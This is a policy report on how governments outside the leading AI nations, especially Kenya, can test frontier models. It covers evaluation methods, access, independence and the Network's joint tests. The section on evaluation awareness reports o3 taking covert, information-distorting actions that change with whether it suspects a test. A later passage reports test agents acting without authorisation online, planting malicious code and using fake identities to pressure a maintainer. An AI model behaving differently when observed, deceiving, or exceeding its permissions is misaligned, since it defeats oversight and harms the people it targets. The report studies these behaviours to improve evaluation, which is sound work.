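# How governments outside the leading AI nations can evaluate frontier AI

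## What it takes to evaluate a frontier model

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. Companies in the United States and China build the most capable ones, and governments elsewhere have to decide what to do with them. In February 2026, Rwanda's government signed a three-year agreement with Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models. The agreement covers health, education and government services, according to Rwanda's Ministry of ICT and Innovation in *Government of Rwanda and Anthropic strengthen partnership to advance AI*. Anthropic says that developer teams across the government will use Claude and its coding tool, and that educators will get 2,000 licences. Neither party's announcement described how the government would test the models before relying on them. Kenya has signed a joint declaration with Anthropic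 on skills, research, safety and public-sector uses, as Nyambura reports in *Kenya signs AI deal with Claude to boost public-sector skills*.

Suppose that a health ministry in such a country has the offer of a model that would answer questions from nurses in rural clinics about care during and after childbirth. Before saying yes, the ministry would want to know how often the answers are wrong, and how often they are wrong in a way that could kill. It would also want to know whether nurses do better with the model than with the printed guidelines they have now. It can ask the developer. To find out for itself, or to check what the developer says, it needs an evaluation: an empirical test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. (Safeguards are the technical measures that stop users from getting harmful information or actions out of a model.)

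A few governments have set up a state body to evaluate advanced models. These bodies are generally called AI safety institutes, although Britain's is named the AI Security Institute and the American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The British institute reports more than 100 technical staff, substantial computing resources and priority access to top models. The leading nations are the United States and China, which build frontier models, and Britain, which leads in testing them along with the United States. Other states differ widely in their resources. Canada, Singapore and Germany have rich public sectors and many engineers. Low-income states such as Rwanda and lower-middle-income states such as Kenya have neither, and evaluating these models is hardest for them.

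### The Network and its guidance

Governments that test models compare methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network). It has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya is the only African member and the only one that is not rich. The Network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025, when Britain became its coordinator, as the UK government announced in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Members do not all want the same things from the group. NIST, the US standards agency that houses the American centre, lists promoting innovation and countering "authoritarian influence" among the American aims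 in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026).

In February 2026 the members published some points of agreement. One, in the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, is that evaluators should consider several languages and cultures, since safeguards may work differently from place to place. In July the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published a fuller document, *Best Practice*, for third-party evaluators, meaning testers outside the company that built the model. It covers automated evaluations, in which software (often another AI model) grades the answers. The Network chose automated evaluations because newcomers will probably start with them.

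The document's scope is narrow. It doesn't cover how to build a new test, how to interpret results, or attacks on safeguards. It also refers readers elsewhere for most issues specific to testing agents, which are models that use tools and take many steps on their own. A ministry that followed it would have sound advice on running a test someone else built, but little on the rest of the childbirth question.

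### One evaluation, from the harm to the decision

Evaluators start by naming the harm they are testing for. For example, when a nurse asks about heavy bleeding after a birth, they can test how often the model's advice departs from the national guidelines in a way that endangers the mother. A general question such as "Is the model safe for nurses?" is too vague to test. The Network wants evaluators to write down in advance why they are testing, what they are measuring and what they are leaving out. They should also measure each skill separately, which here might mean recognising the emergency and getting the dose right.

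France's institute advises evaluators with few resources to start by asking what decision the test will inform, for whom, and which results would change the next step. The AI Security Institute summarises this advice in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). If no result would make the ministry say no, it does not need to pay for the test. This stage needs clinicians, the officials who run the service and someone who knows what a test of a language model can show. It needs no computing power, but probably takes some weeks of meetings.

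Evaluators next need tasks. Many benchmarks, which are published sets of questions with a scoring method, are free to download, and the Network advises evaluators to survey these first. They then have to read the questions and look for known defects. A benchmark may be saturated, meaning that all the strong models score near the top and the score no longer separates them. It may also be contaminated, meaning that its questions have leaked into the training data, so a high score may reflect memory. A ministry will probably find many medical exam questions in English but few that follow its own guidelines, in which case its clinicians have to write the test.

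The precision of the result depends on how many questions they write. If a model answers a share *p* of *n* questions correctly, the standard error of that share is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With 90 right out of 100, the standard error is 3 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 84 and 96 per cent. Narrowing the range to two points either side takes about 860 questions. Rare dangerous answers are even harder to rule out. If 300 questions produce none, the ministry can say with 95 per cent confidence only that the true rate is below about 1 per cent (three divided by the number of questions, a standard approximation). In a service that handles 10,000 questions a day, a rate of 1 per cent would mean 100 dangerous answers daily. These estimates apply to the service only if the test questions resemble the ones that nurses ask.

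The Network's rule of thumb is to use 70 to 80 per cent of the questions to adjust instructions and settings, and to keep the other 20 to 30 per cent unseen until the final run. Only the unseen questions count towards the result, because evaluators could otherwise fit the set-up to the test. Under that rule, evaluators who want 300 final questions must write at least 1,000, though the Network adds that a smaller share can be used for tuning when the set is very large. Someone with statistical training has to calculate these numbers early. Writing and checking the questions then takes weeks of work by clinicians the health service needs elsewhere.

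Evaluators also need access to the model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access into three levels by depth. Black-box access lets evaluators only send the model inputs and read its outputs, although some developers also show them its written reasoning. White-box access lets them inspect or alter the model's internal workings, such as the numbers the network computes on the way to an answer. Grey-box access lies between the two, and might include the probability that the model assigns to each possible next word, or the chance to train it further on the evaluator's own data.

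Depth of access matters because nobody can try every input. Charnock and colleagues point out that black-box methods have proved unreliable for detecting backdoors (hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers) and jailbreaks (inputs that get round the safeguards). Deeper access lets evaluators look for them more directly, but it raises the risk that secrets leak, and it requires specialist machine-learning researchers, whom few ministries employ. An open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, gives white-box access to anyone with the hardware. *Algeria Approves Inter-Ministerial AI Roadmap Built on Sovereign Open-Source Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that Algeria agreed in August 2026 to build AI for its public services on open-source models, and white-box access would be one advantage of that choice.

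The timing of access matters as well as its depth. If evaluators find a problem before release, the company can still change whether and how it releases the model. After release, anyone can buy access, but the commercial product's guardrails may hide what the underlying model can do, and query limits may leave the sample too small. How much these limitations matter depends on the question. A ministry that wants to know how the product handles nurses' questions should test it with its guardrails on. A ministry that fears criminals will use the model to break into the tax authority's computers needs to know what the model can do with the guardrails off, preferably before release.

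Evaluators get little time with a model before its release. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for at least 20 business days for most evaluations, but outside testers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, including Britain's institute, had a week or less. Charnock and colleagues judge that evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests or repeat failed ones, and often find only the obvious weaknesses. Some governments will get no early access. In June 2026, OpenAI limited a new model to vetted partners after pressure from the US government, according to TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors* (2026).

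Running the test is mostly software engineering, and free tools handle much of it. Britain's institute publishes a framework called Inspect, and Singapore has a similar one called Moonshot. Both send questions to a model, handle errors, log the results and come with many public benchmarks. If the developer hosts the model, the heavy computing happens in the developer's data centre, and the evaluator needs an ordinary computer, a reliable connection and money for the queries. An evaluator who hosts a large open-weight model has to own or rent specialised chips. The Network warns that self-hosted models are especially likely to be degraded by compression or a configuration error in ways the average score doesn't reveal.

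A model can give different answers to the same question, even with its randomness setting at zero, so the Network advises asking each question several times. Asking 300 questions ten times each produces 3,000 answers, and 3,000 gradings if a second model marks them. A run of that size usually takes hours, but getting it to work takes much longer, so the Network recommends small test runs before committing the full budget. It quotes no prices and doesn't say whether a cheaper, cut-down evaluation counts as good practice, which matters most to ministries with little money.

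A low score can also be the tester's fault. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that a failure may come from an ambiguous task or a broken set-up rather than a weakness in the model. Instructions that suit one model may make another look worse than it is. Evaluators therefore adjust instructions and settings until a model shows what it can do, a process they call elicitation. They learn it largely through practice and by reading transcripts of failed runs.

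A short program can mark multiple-choice questions, but free-text advice to a nurse needs a judge. Evaluators commonly use a second model with a detailed marking scheme. The Network advises checking that model's marks against human ones on a representative sample, so clinicians are needed again at this stage. The way evaluators combine the marks can greatly change the result. If a model answers a question correctly four times in five, and each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one correct answer in five attempts is 1 − 0.2⁵, or more than 99.9 per cent. The chance that all five are correct is 0.8⁵, about 33 per cent. The higher figure might suit a programmer who can check every attempt and discard the failures. A nurse gets one answer and may have no means of checking it, so her ministry should ask for the single-attempt rate of 80 per cent and a description of the worst answers.

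A score of 80 per cent is hard to interpret without a baseline. The model might save lives if nurses with printed guidelines score 60 on the same questions, but it might cause deaths if they score 95. Comparing the model with an earlier one only requires running the test again, while a human baseline requires recruiting enough nurses for their average to be statistically solid. A human uplift study compares the work of nurses who have the model with that of nurses who do not. Such studies are slow and expensive, but they come closest to answering the ministry's question, because a nurse may ignore good advice or follow bad advice.

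The ministry then has to turn the result into a decision. In *How AI evaluation works in practice*, IDinsight, a research organisation that works on development programmes, reports that practitioners aim for enough clarity, at the right time, to decide whether to continue, adapt or pause. For the childbirth model, adapting could mean a pilot in ten clinics, or a rule that the model never gives doses. The ministry should fix the score that leads to each outcome before it sees any results, because a partner's deadline and a minister's speech will both add pressure to approve the model afterwards. Waiting for certainty also has risks. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. The result applies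 only to the version tested, so the ministry needs to repeat the evaluation for each new version.

### When a model recognises the test

All these steps assume that a model behaves under test as it does in use. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish the two more often, which is called evaluation awareness and makes testing before release less reliable. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment on OpenAI's o3, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The researchers measured how often o3 took covert actions, such as withholding or distorting information that matters to the task. When they deleted passages in which o3 speculated about being in a test, the rate rose from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent. When they inserted such passages in a second comparison, it fell from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent.

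Reading a model's written reasoning does not solve the problem, because a model can recognise that it is being tested without writing this down. When Anthropic examined the internal states of its Claude Mythos Preview model, it found signs of this awareness at a rate of 6.5 per cent, compared with 0.8 per cent in the written reasoning. Both findings required more than black-box access. Apollo Research concludes that evaluators should assume models are always aware of being tested and that this awareness always affects black-box results.

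Apollo Research is in the business of testing models and would gain from the deeper access it recommends. The conclusion is also probably too broad to apply to every kind of test. It is strongest for hidden misbehaviour, where evaluators fear that a model behaves well only when observed. The worry is smaller for knowledge of bleeding guidelines, because a model that gives the right dose in a test at least has the information. A ministry can also easily remove some of the cues by taking its test questions from real clinic queries and keeping the spelling mistakes.

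### Three things called capacity

A government's capacity to evaluate AI can mean the ability to run tests, to read other people's tests critically, or to act on the results. These abilities require different people, and a state may have one without the others.

Running tests costs the most. It takes engineers, subject experts, a statistician, access and a budget, and even rich states lack some of these. In *AI systems are getting more powerful* (Tech Policy Press), a founder of the American government's AI safety effort recalls that its small team had neither the funding nor the access to work alongside the leading developers.

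Reading evaluations critically takes fewer people. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) gives policymakers three questions: what is the claim, what did the evaluators test, and do the two match? It shows how people use GPQA, a respected set of science questions, to support inflated claims about reasoning. The same mismatch could easily arise in the childbirth case if a developer told the ministry that its model was ready to advise nurses and offered a high mark on an English multiple-choice exam as proof. Suspicion is reasonable because, as Abdu and Jacobs (2026) observe, the companies that build and sell AI also play a large part in designing and promoting the evaluations. But good readers probably need some practice at running tests, because without it they will find it hard to notice when others have tuned a model on the final questions or reported only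 the best of five attempts.

Acting on an evaluation result requires legal power and the will to use it. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) argue that existing public law, including procurement rules, already gives authorities a mandate to demand rigorous and continuing evaluation. Laws differ between countries, but any ministry that buys a model can try to write a test into the contract, along with the right to suspend the service if a later version fails. This requires a lawyer rather than engineers, and a minister willing to disappoint a company that may also be supplying free training and credits. The clause will do little unless someone in the ministry can distinguish sound test results from marketing.

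## Who evaluates now, and what makes an evaluation independent

Few lower-income governments seem to employ anyone to run such tests or interpret the results. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams et al., 2025) found that only 26.8 per cent of the African states it measured showed any concrete activity on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI. Kenya and India are the main exceptions among lower-income countries. *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) lists both among the countries that have set up AI safety institutes, alongside Britain, Japan, Singapore and other rich states.

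### Kenya

Kenya came to AI testing through diplomacy. President William Ruto appointed Philip Thigo as special envoy on technology in March 2024, and Thigo represented the country at the Network's first meeting in San Francisco that November, as Mabonga reports in *Ambassador Thigo Leads Kenya's Participation in Historic AI Safety Network Launch*. His office is within the Office of the President and the State Department for Foreign Affairs. Opoku, in *What Kenya gets right on AI governance*, presents Kenya as a model for the rest of Africa. He credits it with seats on international bodies, a national AI strategy and a United Nations resolution on AI's environmental effects, but he mentions no staff or budget for testing.

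Published accounts differ on whether Kenya has an AI safety institute. In August 2025, Segun and colleagues wrote that no African country hosted a dedicated AI safety institute or office. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, describe a Kenyan AI Safety Institute with a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, but no publicly documented computing power of its own. Adan and Wiaterek co-wrote both papers. The two papers probably apply different standards, so that a small team with a government mandate counts as an institute in only one of them. Kenya is less likely to have founded the institute between the two papers, because Adan and colleagues already use the name for the Kenyan team that took part in tests in February and July 2025. They give no headcount, budget or founding law.

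The Network has run three joint tests, and the published reports on the second and third credit the same four Kenyan contributors. Two of them share their names with people who work outside government. Segun and colleagues list a Stephanie Kasaon at AI Action Lab. *Kenya bets Sh152 billion on AI to become Africa's technology hub* (Njaaga, 2026) names a Michael Michie as co-founder and chief executive of EverseTech, a private company. If these are the same people, at least part of Kenya's team came from outside the civil service.

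Relying on outside experts to test AI models would not be unusual. Australia drew on five outside bodies for this work, including a university institute and private security firms, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). Outside experts can do good work, but a government that relies on them has to find them again for each test.

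*Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) estimates that institutes in the Network have an average budget of $10 million and a few dozen staff. The average is probably a poor guide to Kenya, the only member that is not rich. The paper also argues that these institutes can examine only a short list of dangers from frontier models, such as biological and cyber risks, loss of control and election interference, and so miss the harm that ordinary AI systems already do in poorer countries. That overstates how narrow the institutes are, since the joint tests also covered privacy, fraud and leaks of personal information.

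Kenya is still developing its legal powers over AI. On 30 June 2026, the Cabinet set up a standing committee to steer the national AI strategy and coordinate policy, according to *The Standing Cabinet Committee on Artificial Intelligence* by CIPIT, a technology law centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi. A proposed AI Bill would classify AI systems by risk and create a committee to advise on emerging dangers, according to a June summary by the accounting firm EY (2026). The power to advise would not by itself let the committee demand a model for testing or stop a ministry from using one. Capital FM's *Kenya to lead African AI safety initiative* (2026) reports that in September Kenya was also working with Australia, Britain and other countries on a declaration about AI safety, and that it wants particular attention to children.

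Kenya's institute is therefore, in practice, a team that contributes to other people's tests, and it has little ability to obtain a model, test it and get a ministry to consider the results.

### India and other countries

India has an institute on Wählisch's list but no seat in the Network. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Abhishek Singh of the IndiaAI Mission, the government's AI programme, said that some Indian institutions had limited expertise, such as a centre for responsible AI at the Indian Institute of Technology in Madras. He also said that India lacked benchmarks for its 22 official languages. The transcript is in Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026).

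Singh also pointed to promises AI companies had made at the summit to share data on how people use their models and to develop benchmarks in more languages. These promises may give India useful information, but the companies will produce much of it themselves.

Staying outside the Network disadvantages India. No Indian institute took part in the joint tests, even though they covered Telugu and Hindi, which hundreds of millions of Indians speak. Other countries' institutes supplied the speakers and checked the answers.

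The event in New Delhi launched the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, a group of research and civil society organisations from Asia, Africa and Latin America. ("Global South" is a loose name for the poorer countries of those regions.) The network plans to produce benchmarks in several languages, guidelines for government purchasing and an evaluation of AI tools for doctors. All of these would help the ministry with the childbirth model, but the network's members are not state bodies. The Latin American founder is ITS Rio, a Brazilian research organisation that will work on evaluation methods. Urvashi Aneja, who leads the network, expects many Global South countries to have no safety institute of their own in the near term.

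Singapore's institute is one of the most active in the world, but Singapore is rich. Eswatini, a small lower-middle-income country in southern Africa, has a new AI standards centre. The centre aims to help African businesses adopt AI responsibly and to reduce dependence on external assessments, according to Omelo's *Africa seeks control of AI safety as Eswatini launches standards centre*. It could meet those aims by certifying how companies use AI, without testing a frontier model.

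Rich countries also have institutes that exist only on paper. Germany's National Security Council decided in June 2026 to create an institute. By September, four cities were competing to host it, and the government had not decided what would happen when the institute's researchers found a serious risk. Wählisch points out that even the British institute can't necessarily require a company to strengthen its safeguards or delay a release.

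### Independent of whom?

Adan and colleagues call an evaluation independent when the evaluators can use their own judgement about methods and results, and publish their findings, without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the computing power, data, tools, funding or model access. They also require that the evaluators can run and repeat tests, and that their institution lasts long enough to keep testing as models change. An academic who can publish freely but loses access next month would fail the last condition.

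For a government in a lower-income country, undue influence could come from the developer, from a foreign state that supplies access, or from whoever pays.

Developers usually decide who sees a model before release and on what terms. Wählisch argues that an institute that criticises a company too forcefully could lose the company's cooperation. A company can also cite government testing in its own reports without revealing what the testers found. Kenya has a particular difficulty because Thigo's office both represents it in the Network and seeks partnerships with developers. Thigo has held talks with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to Citizen Digital's *Kenya courts global AI firms in push to accelerate digital transformation*. Whitehead (2026) notes in *Kenya Signs Responsible AI Declaration With Anthropic* that Kenya then signed its declaration with the company days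 after Anthropic had named the country in a report on threats.

There is no sign that these talks have affected any test. But an official who had to publish a damaging result about Anthropic's models would risk losing both model access and a partnership. Kenya could reduce this pressure by placing its evaluators in a different part of government from the people who negotiate with companies.

A foreign institute can give a small country access that a company would refuse it, but the institute has its own priorities, which can change with an election. In 2025, the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute and shifted its mission toward national security and American competitiveness. The United States then took no part in the Network's third joint test. A government that depended on the American centre for access would have had no say in either decision. A state that hosts a developer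 might also hesitate to share findings that would hurt the company's sales abroad.

Funders can shape the work by choosing which projects to pay for, even if they never change a result. Germany, the European Union, Canada and Britain helped develop Kenya's national AI strategy, according to The Standard, the newspaper that published Njaaga's article. The strategy needs 152 billion shillings (about $1.2 billion), and donors who supplied part of that would probably want a say in how Kenya spent it.

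The home government is also a funder. Wählisch recommends stable funding, openly stated research priorities and the freedom to publish inconvenient findings, so that results do not depend on the message a ministry wants to send. This advice seems at least as important for an institute close to a president's office as for a German one.

An evaluator that escapes one of these dependencies often has to accept another. It can use a foundation grant instead of a developer's free credits, or rely on a partnership with Britain's institute instead of a developer's goodwill. Without any outside support, it may be unable to test anything. A government can still choose the dependence that matters least for the question it wants to answer. Access through Britain's institute would be a poor basis for judging a British company's product, but a reasonable one for testing an American model's knowledge of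 bleeding after childbirth.

### Who designs the test and who controls what it runs on

Adan and colleagues describe these arrangements with a framework that covers power, access (the terms on which evaluators can use resources), adequacy (whether the evaluation is rigorous and suits its setting) and independence. Its most important distinction is between two kinds of power. Design authority is the power to decide what to test, which method to use and how to score the results. Infrastructure authority is control of the computing power, data, funding and model access that a test requires.

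Design authority can be divided further into framework authority and content authority. An evaluator with framework authority sets the rules, including what counts as harm and how to score an answer. One with content authority contributes questions, data or languages under rules set by someone else. If a health ministry decides which wrong answers about bleeding count as dangerous, it has framework authority. If it only translates 300 questions into Kiswahili for a foreign laboratory, it has content authority at most.

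The two parts of power combine into four configurations:

| Configuration | Design authority | Infrastructure authority | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive collaboration | Others hold it, or the evaluator has a limited share | Others hold it | Hospitals supply scans for a study run abroad |
| Dependent innovation | The evaluator holds it | Others hold it, or there is none | Researchers write a benchmark and run it on a company's free credits |
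| Constrained independence | The evaluator holds it | The evaluator holds it, at least in part | A team uses its own computers but has little money |
| Execution without design | Others hold it | The evaluator can run the tests | An institute runs tests that another institute designed |

Adan and colleagues applied the framework to African evaluation projects from November 2022 to December 2025. They searched academic databases, policy reports and public code, found more than 200 sources, examined 47 closely and kept 12 projects. Three researchers coded every project separately, then discussed disagreements until they agreed. Ten projects tested models or benchmarks. The other two, a Kenyan critique of a medical benchmark and a Rwandan-led review of AI in universities, ran no models.

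A study of ultrasound scans shows what Adan and colleagues mean by extractive collaboration. Hospitals in Algeria, Egypt, Ghana, Malawi and Uganda collected images from 120 patients, and researchers in Barcelona used them to test a model trained on Spanish data. Ten people from African institutions became co-authors for collecting images, but the paper lists no role for them in the design or analysis. According to Adan and colleagues, the African hospitals were kept out of the analysis because they lacked the combination of expertise, institutional capacity and authority. Expensive hardware was not the barrier, since the researchers trained the model on a single ordinary graphics card.

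Uhura was new work that depended on the companies whose models it tested. Masakhane, a community of African language researchers, translated two English benchmarks into six African languages and used them to test models from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI provided free credits and employed several of the co-authors. The team designed and published the work, but the companies could have ended its access at any time, and the team could not see the models' internal workings. Adan and colleagues rate Uhura's independence as partial, which seems generous as a rating of its independence from the developer.

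Free credits rarely last, and the company programmes these projects used all required researchers to apply again. None of the programmes published rules on what researchers could publish. IrokoBench, a set of tests in 17 African languages, drew on five short-term sources of support. All 12 projects had time-limited resources, which makes it hard to test new model versions as they come out.

Only two projects were highly independent, and in both the researchers controlled the design and infrastructure. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation, used a Hewlett Foundation grant to study how much recorded speech a model needs to recognise Kinyarwanda and Kikuyu. The work took about 20 hours on high-end chips. Researchers at South African universities built the other, SAfriSenti, a collection of more than 115,000 tweets in five southern African languages, labelled as positive or negative in tone. They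 used university computers and paid cloud services, had no dedicated funding and relied on volunteers to check the labels.

SAfriSenti shows that a poorly funded team can evaluate models independently, without a national supercomputer, when it can download the model and the task is small. A university department with modest hardware controlled the whole evaluation and released the results. The team was adapting existing language models to a narrow task, and Sunbird trained the speech models that it tested, so neither had to ask a frontier developer for anything. The African projects that tested leading commercial models, such as Uhura, were only partly independent. SAfriSenti doesn't show that the same team could independently test a closed frontier model for dangerous capabilities.

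Adan and colleagues report that design authority alone never raised independence above partial. The evidence for this is limited because, among projects that ran models, it comes from only three cases (Uhura, IrokoBench and AfroBench), and Masakhane was behind all three. The researchers also chose their cases from what was publicly documented, so they cannot say how common each configuration is.

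The larger problem is in the definitions. Adan and colleagues concede that their definition of independence includes the ability to run tests, so some link with infrastructure is guaranteed. They argue that the cases also show that design authority alone can secure only partial independence. Yet their coding rules rate as "partial" any team that controls design and publication but depends on infrastructure that someone else can withdraw. The rules also treat infrastructure authority as the evaluator's only if a provider cannot withdraw the resources at will. A team with design authority alone could therefore never have scored higher than partial, whatever the researchers found.

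Their treatment of money is also debatable. They count a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control because the funder cannot take it back during the funded period. That is fair for a single project, but a permanent institute has to worry about renewal and may avoid subjects its donor dislikes. Sunbird's high rating therefore reflects independence from developers more than independence from funders.

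The framework still helps describe who controls each part of an evaluation. A health minister who hears that local experts "took part" in an evaluation can ask whether those experts set the scoring rules and could rerun the test next year without anyone's permission.

### The three joint tests

The Network's joint tests show how the same division works between governments. In the first, a pilot in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested an open-weight model from Meta on three benchmarks. The second, in February 2025, covered several languages and cybersecurity. The third, in July 2025, tested agents for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cyber risks.

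In the language part of the second test, Singapore's institute used its own software, Moonshot, to test two open-weight models in ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institutes shared the work. They discussed what to test and translated more than 6,000 prompts from English. Singapore ran the tests in every language, and Japan and Australia ran additional tests in Japanese and Mandarin. Singapore then sent out the models' answers with a marking guide. Each institute marked the answers in one to three languages, and Kenya marked those in Kiswahili and wrote the analysis.

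Kenya did more in the third test. It wrote ten new fraud tasks, including phishing and impersonation, and the simulated tools that the agents would use. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the other tasks came from public datasets. Its counts add up to 79 fraud tasks, so Kenya wrote about one in eight. Kenya also translated tasks into Kiswahili, marked answers and helped analyse the cybersecurity results.

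Kenya could add frauds to the test, but Singapore ran Kenya's tasks and supplied the marking guides. Under the shared rules, an agent failed if it carried out even part of a malicious request. That rule is sensible, but a Kenyan fraud investigator might have wanted to count the money lost, or to treat an attempt that any bank would block as less serious. The AI judges that marked the answers also disagreed with human markers most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and the people best placed to notice such errors had the least control over the judges.

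Adan and colleagues recorded what each of the ten members did in each test. That gives 29 records, because the United States missed the third. The main roles they found in the second and third tests are as follows:

| Institute | Second test | Ran models? | Third test | Ran models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Led the language part | Yes | Led the part on fraud and leaks | Yes |
| United Kingdom | Led the cybersecurity part | Yes | Led the cybersecurity part | Yes |
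| Japan | Helped to lead the language part | Yes | Marked and analysed Japanese answers | No record |
| Australia | Commented on the cybersecurity analysis | Yes | Added ways of measuring results | Yes |
| France | Supplied a cybersecurity benchmark | No record | Contributed tasks and extra measures | Yes |
| South Korea | Marked and analysed Korean answers | No record | Tried other settings and model sizes | Yes |
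| EU AI Office | Joined the discussions | No record | Helped to analyse the cybersecurity tests | Yes |
| Canada | Marked and analysed Cantonese and Farsi answers | No record | Marked and analysed Farsi answers | No record |
| Kenya | Marked and analysed Kiswahili answers | No record | Wrote fraud tasks and marked Kiswahili answers | No record |
| United States | Commented on the cybersecurity analysis | No record | Took no part | No |

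In the third test, four institutes contributed substantially to the design without leading: those of Australia, France, South Korea and Kenya. Kenya's was the only one with no record of running a model. The EU AI Office, by contrast, ran cybersecurity tests that others had designed.

Seven of the 29 records are blank because the report on the pilot names only its three leaders. Official accounts also disagree about who led. Adan and colleagues give Japan no leading role in the third test and no record of running models in it, but *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from the Australian Department of Industry, names Japan as a leader alongside Britain and Singapore. If the Australian account is right, it undercuts the claim by Adan and colleagues that the leading institutes ran the models in every test. Reports also tend to describe the leaders' work in more detail,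 so "no record" may sometimes mean that an institute ran models but the report left it out.

### Did Canada and Kenya choose their roles?

Explanations based on poverty don't easily fit Canada, a rich country with many AI researchers but no record of running a model in any of the three tests. It translated, marked and analysed answers in Cantonese and Farsi, and helped with the cybersecurity analysis. Adan and colleagues conclude that the division of labour reflects how the tests are organised as well as national income. Thigo made a broader version of this point in New Delhi, saying that "the global north of artificial intelligence is two countries and a few companies".

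Canada's record may instead reflect a sensible way to share work, since Canada could probably have run the tests itself but left this to Singapore. Having ten institutes run the same test would waste money, and the Network needed Farsi and Kiswahili speakers more than it needed more computers. Kenya may have made the same choice. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that documents cannot show whether either country chose its role, and they plan to interview the people involved.

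Small teams also have good reasons to leave some tests to others. In July 2026, agents that the British institute was testing took unauthorised actions on the live internet. One tried to insert malicious code into a real software project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer. The institute had given the agents internet access and was not actively monitoring them. If this can happen to an institute with more than 100 technical staff, a team of four would be wise to begin with safer tests than cyberattacks.

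What a country could do if the joint testing arrangement ended matters more than its role in one test. Canada could probably hire engineers, rent computing power and run its own evaluation within months. Kenya might manage part of this. The second test used open-weight models, and Singapore published the datasets and scoring measures with its free software. One of the models, Gemma 2, has 27 billion parameters, which take up 54 gigabytes at two bytes each and fit on a single high-end chip that Kenya could rent by the hour. The Kenyan team could therefore probably repeat the Kiswahili test on that model without permission from Singapore or Google, and could change the scoring rules if it disagreed with them.

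The third test would be harder to repeat, because one of the agents ran on a closed model that only its developer can provide. Adan and colleagues want future joint tests to give every participant direct access to models and computing power, on written terms that last several years. They also want each participant to lead the testing of at least one category of harm, including its scoring, and to keep the right to publish separately. They judge that Kenya's role in the third test did not fully meet any of these conditions. Direct access would cost the leading institutes money and might require a developer's consent. Letting Kenya set the scoring rules for fraud in Kiswahili would cost much less, and the Network could do it in the next test.

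## Which risks need a local assessment

A small evaluation team in Nairobi or Kigali doesn't need to repeat every test that Britain and Singapore run. Some results hold anywhere, while others change with the language, the law or the people who use the model. To tell them apart, it helps to split a risk into four parts: what the model can do, how well its safeguards hold, who will use it, and how exposed the country is.

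For deliberate misuse, the parts roughly multiply:

*H* = *N* × *s* × *c* × *L*

*H* is the expected harm in a year, and *N* is the number of times people try to use the model to cause that harm. A share *s* of those attempts gets past the safeguards, and in a share *c* of the ones that do, the model's help is good enough for the attempt to succeed. *L* is the loss from each successful attempt. The harm due to the model is *H* minus the harm the same people would have caused without it.

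A model's capabilities vary least between countries. A model that can find a flaw in a common web server can find it in London or Kampala. How well safeguards work depends more on language, because developers train and test them mostly in English. Users also differ from country to country. Bengio and colleagues report that over half the population uses AI in some countries, but probably less than 10 per cent in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. A country's exposure depends on its infrastructure, what its people do online and how quickly its institutions can respond.

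What counts as harm can depend on national law. In the Network's multilingual test, one prompt asked for T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* to see whether a model would infringe copyright. Canada's markers pointed out that the poem's Canadian copyright had expired in 2016, so supplying it there would not have been an infringement.

### A model that finds software flaws

The cybersecurity part of the Network's agentic test measured a similar skill. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how evaluators from Britain, the EU and Australia gave two open-weight models 40 professional-level tasks from the Cybench benchmark and 79 easier ones from Intercode. In each task, the model had ten attempts to find a hidden string of text by exploiting a weakness in a practice system.

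The choice of benchmark affected the success rate more than anything else the evaluators varied. Rewording the instructions or removing one tool made no significant difference. Doubling the amount of text a model could process before it had to stop produced almost no extra successes. The models also ran into faults in the practice environment on 13 to 40 per cent of the tasks they failed, so the scores may understate their skill. These findings apply in any country. The scores are a poor guide to today's much stronger models, but Kenya could use newer scores from Britain without running its own tests.

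Safeguards against this kind of misuse also differ little between countries, since an attacker can write in English or strip the safeguards from an open-weight model. Attackers may live anywhere, so local AI adoption hardly affects *N*.

That leaves exposure, which only the country itself can assess. It needs to know what software its tax authority, power company and mobile-money operators run, and how long they take to install a fix. An agency that takes 90 days gives attackers about 13 times as long as one that takes a week. To find this out, the country needs to survey computers but doesn't need access to a model. Segun and colleagues note that Africa already has computer incident response teams, and these are probably better placed to do the survey than an AI safety institute.

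### Safeguards in ten languages

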